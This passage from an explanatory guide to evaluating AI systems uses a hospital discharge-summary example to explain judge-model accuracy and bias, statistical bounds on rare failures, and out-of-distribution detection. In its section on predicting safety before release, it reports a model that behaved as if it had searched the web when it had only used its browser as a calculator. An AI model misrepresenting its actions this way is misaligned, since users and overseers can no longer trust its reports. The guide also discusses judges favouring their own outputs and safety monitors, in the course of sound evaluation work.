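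Without this last step, the method would favour drafts that leave things out. Chen and colleagues note that an empty answer counts as factual under the usual convention, so they add other measures, such as whether the output contains enough correct information to answer the question.

The earlier steps can also go wrong. If the grader had kept "We stopped her ramipril because her blood pressure was low" as one claim, the pharmacy record would have seemed to support it. If the grader had looked only at the pharmacy record, it would have missed the contradiction in the Day 2 note. The method also checks the letter only against the record, so it can't catch errors that the letter repeats from the notes.

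NIST's *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems* describes automated checks, each run by a judge model, for three different meanings of "supported". One tests whether the cited passage supports the sentence, another whether the sentence keeps the source's balance and degree of certainty, and a third whether the evidence is strong enough for a claim that broad. If a radiologist writes that a scan "suggests" a clot and a letter citing the report says the patient has one, a loose check for support might pass the letter, but a check on certainty should not.

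The scoring doesn't necessarily need a large model. Chen and colleagues compared language models with small models built to judge whether one text supports another. On biographies, competition mathematics and search-engine questions, the small models matched or beat the language models with less than a hundredth of the computation. Hospital records may be harder. Under one of the rules they tried, a claim counts as contradicted if any sentence in the source contradicts it. Mrs K's admission note might well say to continue ramipril, and the rule would then reject the correct claim that the ward later stopped it.

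### Expert review and Cohen's kappa

Validators usually check the other methods against experts, although experts are slow and don't always agree. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Beyond Consensus* that grading five models' feedback on 366 short student programs took 200 hours of work.

Raw agreement between graders is a misleading measure. If two doctors each pass 95% of drafts at random, without reading them, they will agree on 90.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

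κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the two τ-bench audits, Kirgis and colleagues flagged 25 of the 50 tasks and the earlier auditors flagged 24. Both flagged the same 20 tasks and cleared the same 21, so they agreed on 41 of 50, or 82%. They disagreed on the other 9, although they were careful and had a written policy to consult. With those totals, chance alone would produce 0.50 × 0.48 + 0.50 × 0.52 = 50% agreement, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64.

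Two graders can agree often largely by chance. In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026), a judge model and a programmatic check both graded 99 transcripts of retail customer service. They agreed on 74%, but chance alone would have produced agreement of about 71%, so kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.09. The low kappa means that neither grader can stand in for the other, though it doesn't show which one was wrong.

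### How accurate judge models are

A judge model is a language model that grades another system's outputs, usually against written criteria. It can read the hospital's 100,000 summaries a year, which no team of doctors could. To validate it, the hospital needs a sample of summaries that both the judge and doctors have graded. Kirgis and colleagues recommend using a balance of good and bad cases, none of which were used to refine the judge's instructions. The hospital then uses the sample to calculate kappa and, separately, how often the judge passes good summaries and bad ones.

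Jain and colleagues show why the separate rates matter. They had 14 language models write feedback on the 366 faulty programs, then had the same models judge all the feedback as valid or invalid. Experts had graded the feedback from six of the models. Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy concealed this weakness because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that passed everything would have been right more than 92% of the time.

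Using several judges helped only a little. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback, as expected when most of the judges miss most errors. Rejecting feedback whenever at least 4 of the 14 judges objected raised this to 30.9%, while passing 95.5% of the valid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone caught 53.5% but passed only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share of any judge.

Those judges all date from 2025 or earlier, but *UDHRBench* (2026) still reports leniency. It compares four judges with human labels on whether answers comply with human rights. Grok, Gemini and Fanar, an Arabic-focused model, missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged good answers. For Fanar, the ratio of missed violations to false flags ranged from about 5 to 1 up to 20 to 1, depending on the prompt. ChatGPT more often made the opposite error, so the hospital can't assume that its judge is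 lenient, or correct for leniency by a standard amount.

Judges also respond to things other than quality. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews studies in which judges favoured an answer for its position in a pair, its length or its sentiment. Judges may also favour or underrate their own output. In an experiment reported in *UDA* (2025), several large models judged pairs of answers from the Arena Hard benchmark. Compared with how the other judges rated the same answers, the models' bias towards their own ranged from −38% to +90%.

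A strong model may give its own answers higher scores because they are better, which is easy to mistake for self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgments of the same answers, and counts only the difference as bias. The hospital could do the same with its doctors' grades. It would also be wise to choose a judge from a different model family than the model that writes the drafts, since the same gap in knowledge could cause one model to leave out a necessary kidney test and a related model to miss the omission.

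### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

If the hospital knows how often its judge errs in each direction, it can correct the pass rate. Let p be the true share of good outputs, a the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and b the share of bad outputs that it passes. The judge passes a·p of all outputs correctly and b·(1 − p) wrongly, so

observed pass rate = a·p + b·(1 − p).

Multiplying out gives b + (a − b)·p, and therefore

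p = (observed pass rate − b) / (a − b),

provided that a is greater than b. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

Suppose the hospital uses a judge to check that each summary is complete, which means it includes every item on a fixed list, such as changes to medicines, results still awaited and follow-up appointments. This standard is stricter than having no serious errors, since many omissions would not affect treatment. The judge passes 95% of summaries. In a sample that doctors also graded, it passed 99% of complete summaries and 50% of incomplete ones. The share of summaries that are complete is therefore p = (0.95 − 0.50) / (0.99 − 0.50) = 0.918, so about 8% are incomplete, rather than the 5% that the judge rejected. In every 1,000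 summaries, the judge passes 909 of about 918 complete ones and 41 of about 82 incomplete ones.

This judge misses half of the incomplete summaries, even though it agrees with the doctors on 95% of all summaries, with a kappa of about 0.6. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns that high agreement doesn't justify using a judge's raw scores. In simulated comparisons between systems, the risk of finding a nonexistent difference was highest when agreement was "almost perfect", for many measures of agreement on numerical scores. In one demonstration, a real judge with "substantial agreement" produced a false finding that looked highly significant.

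The corrected figure is uncertain too, because a and b are estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that about 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. If the judge graded 600 summaries, and the hospital estimated a and b from 100 complete and 100 incomplete ones, the interval for the share of incomplete summaries runs from about 0.4% to 13.5%. Most of that width comes from uncertainty in a. Because nearly all summaries are complete, the corrected figure changes considerably depending on whether the judge wrongly rejects 1% of them or 3%.

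If 8% of summaries are incomplete, doctors would have to read about 1,200 random summaries to find even 100 incomplete ones. The hospital could instead create incomplete summaries by deleting items from complete ones, but a judge may notice these deletions more easily than natural omissions, which would make b look too low.

With so much human grading, a judge may add little to the estimate. Lee and colleagues compared estimates from corrected judge scores with estimates from the same number of human grades alone. None of seven judges was accurate enough to give the more precise estimate on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark. The hospital's judge would not be accurate enough by their criterion. It could still help doctors choose which summaries to reread, since about 41 of the 50 it rejects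 in every 1,000 are incomplete.

### Why unfamiliar cases need a new check

The correction holds when the share of good outputs changes, as Lee and colleagues show, but only if a and b stay the same. When the transplant clinic opens, b may well rise, because a judge that hasn't learned that transplant summaries should give a drug's target blood level won't flag a summary that omits it.

Suppose the judge still passes 95% of all summaries and 99% of complete ones, but now passes 80% of incomplete ones. Then p = (0.95 − 0.80) / (0.99 − 0.80) = 0.789, so about 21% of the clinic's summaries are incomplete. The hospital would see no change in the raw score, and if it applied the old correction, it would report that 8% are incomplete. That figure would look more trustworthy than the raw score because it had been corrected.

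Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found shifts of this kind with real judges. The study measured a − b, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often. When Gemma 4 31B judged answers by a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, a − b was 0.64 on mathematics questions and 0.18 on biology questions from the same benchmark. It also varied with the model being tested, and was 0.53 when the same judge graded Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions. Applying the judge's error rates for one model to the other could even make the better model appear worse, with high apparent confidence. The study tested only two small models on a handful of subjects, so the size of the effect may not carry over to hospital letters, but it gives good reason not to assume that a and b are fixed properties of a judge.

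The hospital therefore needs doctors to grade a new sample from the clinic, and they will probably disagree more than they did about ordinary patients. General physicians may have no settled view on whether a missing target level makes a summary incomplete. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. If neither is true, a and b partly measure the doctors' uncertainty. Transplant specialists should agree on the list of required items before anyone grades, and the hospital should calculate kappa separately for the clinic.

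With the new sample, the hospital can use prediction-powered inference, which Arawjo recommends. In its simplest form, this method adjusts the judge's pass rate on all the clinic's summaries by the average difference between the doctors' grades and the judge's on the sample. If the judge passes 95 of 100 sampled summaries and the doctors pass 79, the hospital subtracts 16 percentage points from the judge's overall pass rate. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worthwhile if the squared correlation between its grades and people's is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The hospital's judge has a squared correlation of about 0.38 on ordinary patients and 0.13 in the transplant clinic, where the hospital would do better to rely on the doctors' grades alone.

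## From a test result to an expected failure rate

The doctors found 4 serious errors in the 600 drafts they graded. The medical director needs to know how many to expect among the 100,000 summaries the system will draft next year. Estimating that number takes some arithmetic and an assumption about how the tested cases relate to the rest.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is a system's performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

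Benchmark accuracy is useful to the hospital only as an estimate of accuracy on other patients. The 600 test patients went home last year and don't need new summaries.

The best estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy are usually about the same, but generalized accuracy is more uncertain. If the hospital ran the system thousands of times on the same 600 cases, it would know the benchmark accuracy almost exactly. It would still be uncertain about the generalized accuracy, because another 600 patients would have given a somewhat different result. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

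The wider population is easier to define for the hospital than for most benchmarks, because the hospital drew its cases at random from a list of last year's discharges. People who write exam questions for a benchmark do not draw them from a list, so "similar questions" means something like the other questions they might have written.

### Question difficulty and run-to-run variation

A test score varies because some questions are harder than others, and also because a system can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Keller and colleagues separate these with a generalized linear mixed model, a kind of regression that is well established in other fields but uncommon in AI evaluation. A simple version for one system is

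log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = μ + bᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of a correct answer to question i, μ is the system's general level, and bᵢ is how much easier or harder question i is than usual. The model treats the bᵢ as random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². To fit it, an evaluator needs several runs of each question. If the system gets some questions right on all ten runs and others wrong on all ten, the estimate of σ² will be large. If it gets every question right on about eight runs in ten, σ² will be close to 0, and nearly all the variation is between runs.

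The split determines whether more runs are worth paying for. With n questions and K runs of each,

variance of the average score = B/n + W/(nK),

where B is the variance of pᵢ between questions and W is the average variance between runs of the same question. This is the uncertainty in generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed and the B/n term disappears.

Suppose a system scores 83% on each of two 100-question tests. On the first, it always gets the same 83 questions right. On the second, it has an 83% chance of answering each question correctly. After a single run, the standard error of generalized accuracy is 3.8 percentage points for both. Running each question ten times reduces it to 1.2 points on the second test but doesn't change it on the first, where reducing it requires more questions.

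NIST describes a milder case of this in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A set of models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. The models answered each penguin question more consistently between runs than each fallacy question, but the penguin questions differed more from one another. An evaluator with money left over should probably spend it on adding questions to "Penguins in a Table" and running "Formal Fallacies" more times.

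The study tested 22 frontier models on BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) and Global-MMLU Lite (which compares performance across languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the different methods gave similar accuracy estimates but confidence intervals of different widths. For generalized accuracy, the usual calculation from a simple average gave valid intervals, extra runs of each question narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further. For benchmark accuracy, the usual calculation gave intervals that were much too wide, because it included uncertainty about the choice of questions.

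Chemistry questions had particularly high fitted difficulties for the 22 models. The question writers' own difficulty labels were only weakly related to the fitted difficulties, so the hospital should be wary of asking doctors to pick out the "difficult" patients and testing mainly on those.

The mixed model's narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, for example about how difficulty is distributed. The model would also help little with the hospital's 600 drafts, because each case was run only once and there were four errors. No model can use such data to distinguish a patient whose draft always goes wrong from one whose draft goes wrong one time in ten.

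### What a clean test rules out

Suppose the failure that worries the hospital most is a dose wrong by a factor of ten. None of the four serious errors was of this kind, so the test found 0 in 600. If p is the true rate and the n cases are independent random draws, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the test fails to rule out with 95% confidence:

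(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the same bound for small clinical studies. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, the bound is about 3/n unless n is small. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that surgeons use 3/n, for n above 30, to interpret reports of operations with no complications.

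For 600 cases the bound is 0.5%, so the hospital's clean result is compatible with up to about 500 tenfold dose errors a year. The true number may be far lower. When failures are rare, it is easy to get a clean result by luck. If the true rate were 0.1%, or 100 errors a year, a test of 600 cases would have a 55% chance of finding none.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the strength of a clean result by comparing how likely it is under two possible failure rates. For no failures in 600 cases and rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is (0.99/0.995)⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so the result favours the lower rate by about 20 to 1. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.74, so the same result is very weak evidence for the lower rate.

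Kaur applied this kind of calculation to eight public test suites with between 250 and 2,100 prompts. If a model fails on 1% of prompts, a test needs 299 prompts to have less than a 5% chance of finding no failures, and seven of the eight suites are that large. If it fails on 0.1%, the test needs about 3,000 prompts, which is more than any of the suites has. Kaur assumed these failure rates, but the arithmetic holds for any test with independent cases. Existing suites can therefore provide good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones.

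When a test finds failures, the upper bound is the failure rate at which the test would have a 5% chance of finding that many or fewer. Four serious errors in 600 give an upper bound of about 1.5%, or 1,500 a year, more than twice the observed 0.7%. The same calculation explains the hospital's limit of six. At a true rate of 2%, a test of 600 would find six or fewer errors 4.4% of the time and seven or fewer 8.7% of the time, so six is the highest count that rules out 2% with 95% confidence.

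Showing that one system is better than another takes many more cases. Kaur calculates that to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each system. If the hospital's supplier offers a new model that halves the number of serious errors, a second test of 600 drafts will probably not confirm the improvement.

### Rare groups and oversampling

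The 3/n rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes about side effects in patients of a given age or sex. But n is then the number of cases in the subgroup, and the hospital's subgroups vary widely in size.

| Patients | Cases tested | Tenfold dose errors found | Highest rate not ruled out | Errors a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
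| All inpatients | 600 | 0 | 0.5% | About 500 of 100,000 |
| Those with a rare disease | 18 | 0 | 15% | About 460 of 3,000 |
| New transplant clinic | 0 | None possible | No bound | Every summary |

The test gives the clinic no bound on the system's failure rate, p, for transplant patients because it included none. With zero cases, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)⁰, which equals 1 whatever p is. Even a system that got every transplant dose wrong would pass.

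To bring the rare-disease bound down to 0.5%, the hospital needs about 600 rare-disease cases. Since these make up 3% of discharges, a random sample would have to contain about 20,000 drafts. If two doctors each spend ten minutes on every draft, grading them would take nearly 6,700 hours. The hospital can instead oversample, which means deliberately choosing more cases from a group than its share of the population would give. It can draw 600 at random from last year's 3,000 rare-disease discharges and grade them in 200 hours.

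Oversampling distorts the overall figure until someone corrects it. Suppose the doctors find 30 serious errors in the 600 rare-disease drafts, in addition to the 2 they had already found among the 582 other drafts. Pooling the two samples gives 32 errors in 1,182, or 2.7%, but that rate describes a hospital where half the patients have rare diseases. Weighting each group by its real share gives

0.03 × 5% + 0.97 × 0.34% ≈ 0.48%.

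Even a test of 600 cases reveals little about any one rare disease. If a disease accounts for 20 summaries a year, the hospital could test all 20 from last year, find no tenfold dose errors and still be unable to rule out an error rate of 14%. For patients with rare diseases, the specialist's check is a better safeguard than a larger test.

### Related cases and repeated runs

All these bounds assume independent cases. If the 600 drafts came from 60 doctors' patients, ten for each doctor, and one doctor's notes tend to confuse the system, failures will come in clusters. Kaur uses a standard correction, in which the effective sample size is

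n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of cases in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 10 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 600 cases count for about 316, and the bound on tenfold dose errors nearly doubles to about 0.9%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends calculating the reported bound from a model in which the failure rate varies between clusters.

Repeated runs are an extreme case of clustering. If the hospital reached 600 summaries by drafting 30 for each of 20 rare-disease patients, it would learn a lot about the system's performance on those patients, but its evidence about other rare-disease patients would still rest on 20 cases.

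Published reports do not always make clear which unit they count. Kaur gives the example of the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response judged worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The 95% interval for the failure rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but readers cannot calculate the failure rate per response because the card does not give the number of bad responses.

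### Forecasting failures that the test never shows

A bound on the failure rate shows which rates a test has not ruled out, but the actual rate may be far from the bound. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people use these models so heavily that failures nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in use. Several groups have therefore tried to forecast rare failures from small tests.

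A single pass or fail doesn't show how often the model would fail if the same prompt were run again. The drafts for two patients may both pass, even though the model would fail on 1 run in 10 for one patient and 1 run in 10,000 for the other. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) found that models with similar scores after a few runs of each prompt could have substantially different failure rates under repeated sampling. Broadwater treats each run as an independent trial but warns that if runs are correlated, for instance because of a temporary fault in the service, the calculated uncertainty will be too small.

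Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, provide the starting point for most of this work. Their method begins with an estimate of each test query's failure probability p, which an evaluator can get by running the query many times and counting failures. They convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. If one query in n has a score of at least ψ, then

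log(1/n) ≈ aψ + b

for some constants a and b. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to a much larger n.

To see the extrapolation at work, suppose the hospital reruns 1,000 cases many times. One case in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability of at least 1%. On a straight line, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor. Here −log p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of two thirds. Two more steps take it to about 2.0, so among 100,000 patients the worst case should have a failure probability of about 13%. (With real data the hospital would fit ten points instead of two.)

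Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk, the highest failure probability of any query, in sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts, made by fitting a line to the highest scores, were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

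That is impressive for an extrapolation of this length, but a factor of ten is a wide margin. A forecast of 13% would count as a success whether the true figure was 2% or 90%. Because each line is based on only ten queries, the result also depends on which queries happened to be in the test. For the headline figures, Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one specific bad output from the model's token probabilities, instead of running each query repeatedly. They tried repeated sampling in a smaller experiment with 10,000 queries, and in 75% of cases the method correctly predicted whether the highest failure probability would exceed 50%.

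The worst-query risk also differs from the expected number of failures. If each of 100,000 patients a year had a 1 in 50,000 chance of a tenfold dose error, no single case would look dangerous, but the hospital should still expect two errors a year, with an 86% chance of at least one. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure, and found that it can be high even when no single query has a high chance of failing.

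### Estimating small probabilities with fewer runs

Finding rare failures by repeated sampling takes many runs. If a prompt fails on 1 run in 10,000, an evaluator who runs it 500 times has a 95% chance of seeing no failure.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to create a version that fails more often, sample outputs from that version, and weight each failure by how much less likely the original model was to produce the same text:

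estimated failure probability = average of [failure (1 or 0) × original model's probability / altered model's probability].

Suppose the altered version fails on 1 run in 10, so about 50 of 500 outputs are failures. If the original model was on average a thousandth as likely to write each of those failures, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. In tests on open models, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from 10,000 ordinary runs. It requires access to the model's weights, which a hospital that rents its model doesn't have.

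Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each query 25 times without trying to provoke failures. Rewording a query could change its failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt may be badly wrong for a paraphrase of it. They used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecasts were good. But they split the rewordings at random, so most of the original queries probably had versions in both parts, which made the test easier than forecasting for queries on new subjects.

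Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. Their method starts many responses to the same prompt and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it copies partial responses that seem to be heading towards a failure and drops some of the others, adjusting the weights so that the total probability stays the same. Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate is unbiased however the method groups the partial responses, though a poor grouping makes it less precise. An evaluator can reuse the same responses if the definition of failure changes, which would suit a hospital whose doctors still disagree about what counts as a serious error.

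Provoking failures is harmless when the output is a draft that nobody will send, but *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that it can be dangerous when an agent takes real actions. The paper trains the agents themselves so that a small set of tasks better predicts their worst failures in a large one.

### How to score an estimator

An estimate of a very small probability can be wrong by a factor of a thousand and still look close to the truth, because both numbers are nearly zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) shows that the choice of scoring rule can determine which method appears best.

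One study considers a narrower problem, which is to estimate how often a model that always picks its most likely next token will pick a particular token on random inputs. The true probabilities, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, were known from earlier work that ran small models on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Some methods searched for inputs that lead to the token, found none, and estimated a probability of exactly 0. Common scoring rules that use logarithms or reciprocals give an estimate of 0 an infinite or undefined loss, so these methods could not be compared with the rest under those rules.

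Parulekar and Liu score an estimate p of a true probability q by the integral

∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p is 0, and α controls how much worse it is to guess too low than too high. If ε is negligible, an α of 1.5 penalises a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate equally, while an α of 2 penalises the underestimate almost five times as heavily as the overestimate.

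When overestimates and underestimates were penalized roughly equally, the paper's own method did best on two of the three models and tied on the third. It reaches the rare event through a series of easier steps, much as six steps that each have a 1 in 10 chance combine to 1 in a million. When underestimates were penalized more heavily, an older method did best because it tended to guess too high. A hospital estimating how often a model makes dangerous dose errors might well prefer the older method, since an unnecessary check does less harm than a missed overdose. But the models tested had only one, two and four layers, so the ranking may not hold for the large models that hospitals use.

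### What depends on the test cases resembling live ones

Both the bounds and the forecasts require test inputs and live inputs to come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues assume this explicitly and leave changes in the inputs to later work. Kaur shows that if the distributions differ, a system can pass every test and still fail on close to 100% of live inputs.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the assumption works for OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The researchers took recent conversations with an older model, had a newer model write the next reply, and measured the failure rate in each of 20 categories. These predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates in live use after release.

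The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It concerned the model using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which happened in 35.2 of every 100,000 live replies instead of the predicted 1.7. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test and live environments, rather than to changes in what users asked. With a perfectly matched environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Old inputs also made predictions worse, raising the average error from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold when public conversations from 2023 and 2024 replaced recent ones.

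Their method was also no more accurate overall than predicting that every failure rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, which is where a forecast is most useful. The method also can't reliably detect very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of 1 million, so Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting for it afterwards, as the hospital does with rare diseases.

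If the hospital's patients change, some of its conclusions still hold because they cover only the cases or prompt it tested. Benchmark accuracy on the 600 old cases is still correct, and so is an estimate of how often one exact prompt fails, as long as the configuration stays the same.

If only the mix of patients changes, the hospital can recalculate the overall rate of serious errors from the oversampled test's error rates, without a new test. Suppose the share with rare diseases rises from 3% to 10%, but the patients within each group are like those it tested. The overall rate then rises from 0.48% to about 0.81%.

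If the patients within a group change, the group's error rate and its upper bound no longer apply. A forecast of the worst case no longer applies either, since a new kind of patient may be riskier than any of the ten cases that determined the line. Rerunning the old cases, even many times, will not correct these estimates.

For the transplant clinic, the hospital has no earlier rate to adjust. If 2,000 of next year's 100,000 summaries come from the clinic, the test result still gives an upper bound of about 490 tenfold dose errors among the other 98,000. It gives no upper bound for the clinic's 2,000, so the highest overall rate that the hospital can't rule out rises from 0.5% to about 2.5%.

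## Measuring how far live inputs have moved from the tested ones

Someone had planned and announced the transplant clinic, so the hospital knew that its test didn't cover it. Other changes happen without notice. For example, a neighbouring hospital might close its stroke ward, or doctors might start dictating notes that they used to type. To look for such changes, the hospital can compare live records with the ones it tested. This takes much less work than grading because the hospital doesn't need to know which drafts are right.

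The hospital can use the comparison to flag a single record that is unlike the tested ones, so that a doctor can check its draft with extra care. It can also use the comparison to detect a change in the records as a whole, which would mean that its estimated failure rate may be out of date. These tasks need different methods, because the records as a whole can change even if each one resembles a record in the test. This could happen if the share of patients with rare diseases rose from 3% to 10%. Tamang and colleagues note that researchers have not settled on the best way to detect shift in complex data.

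### Flagging a single unfamiliar record

Detectors for single inputs score each input and flag it if the score passes a threshold. Validators usually set the threshold using familiar inputs, for example so that the detector flags 1% of them.

One common score is distance in embedding space. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar texts tend to get similar numbers. The hospital averages the embeddings of all the tokens in a record to get a single list, z. It does the same for a set of reference records and calculates their mean, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how the numbers spread out and vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new record is then

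d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

The squared Mahalanobis distance, d², measures how far a record is from the mean relative to the usual spread. Suppose each record has two numbers that vary independently, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A record that is 10 away from the mean on only the first number has a d² of 1, but a record that is 10 away on only the second has a d² of 100. Measuring the distance to the nearest reference records works better when the reference records form several separate clusters.

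If the hospital rents the model that writes the drafts, it can calculate these distances with a separate open model. But it needs many reference records, because embeddings often contain a thousand numbers or more, and 600 records are too few to estimate how those numbers vary together. It could use last year's full archive.

Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, tried these methods on a model trained to summarise BBC news, with thresholds that flagged 5% of BBC articles. Mahalanobis distance flagged 99.8% of chat dialogues but only 8% of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The nearest-neighbour method flagged under 1% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles. Such small shifts can still cause failures. Earlier researchers found that a summariser trained on BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted".

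If transplant records differ from the hospital's other records about as much as CNN articles differ from BBC articles, the same threshold would flag about 160 of the clinic's 2,000 records a year and 4,900 of the other 98,000. Doctors would soon stop paying attention to the flags.

Hofmann and colleagues attribute many of the misses to averaging. For example, if every familiar text has one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), and every unfamiliar text has tokens at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), then all of the texts have the same average, (0, 0), and can't be distinguished by it. The method Hofmann and colleagues propose learns how much weight to give each token, and flagged 87% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles.

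Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, preferably one trained on familiar texts. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it, then for a text of n tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ).

Perplexity is also an average, so it has a similar weakness. If a record has 1,000 tokens and the model gave each a probability of 0.5, its perplexity is 2. If ten of those tokens instead had a probability of 1 in 10,000, perplexity would rise only to 2.18, even though those ten could be the name and dose of a drug that the hospital has never used. Perplexity also requires token probabilities, which some suppliers don't provide, and it may raise false alarms for records full of codes that the system handles well.

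Suresh and colleagues, who tested the effect of typos on accuracy, also looked for signs of unfamiliarity inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activations from a small number of "features", chosen from thousands. An unfamiliar text tends to need more features, or rarer ones, and the autoencoder may still rebuild its activations poorly. Their energy score adds these together:

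energy = (reconstruction error / s) + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ),

where s is the median reconstruction error on training data, zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active, and pᵢ is how often it was active in training. A feature that was active 1% of the time has a weight of 4.6, and one that was active half the time has a weight of 0.

For a small model trained on stories without typos, the mean score rose from 527.9 to 568.7 when half the words contained a typo. With typos in 20% of the words, many texts scored no higher than clean ones. On those texts, the energy score was almost uncorrelated with Mahalanobis distance, so the choice of method largely determines which texts get flagged. The energy score also requires access to the model's activations, which the hospital doesn't have.

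False alarms are most likely for inputs that are unusual but harmless. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) combined a classifier that looks for unsafe conversations with a Mahalanobis detector, and set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar, harmless conversations. The combination flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. With perplexity in place of Mahalanobis distance, it flagged 10.9%. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the Mahalanobis detector's reference data reduced its false alarms to 7.6%. It still caught 44.8% of new kinds of unsafe conversation, compared with 38.8% for the classifier alone.

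A new template for admission notes could set off alarms on every record in the hospital. The hospital could stop the alarms by adding these records to the reference data, but that would provide no evidence that the system handles them correctly. Doctors should grade some of the affected drafts first.

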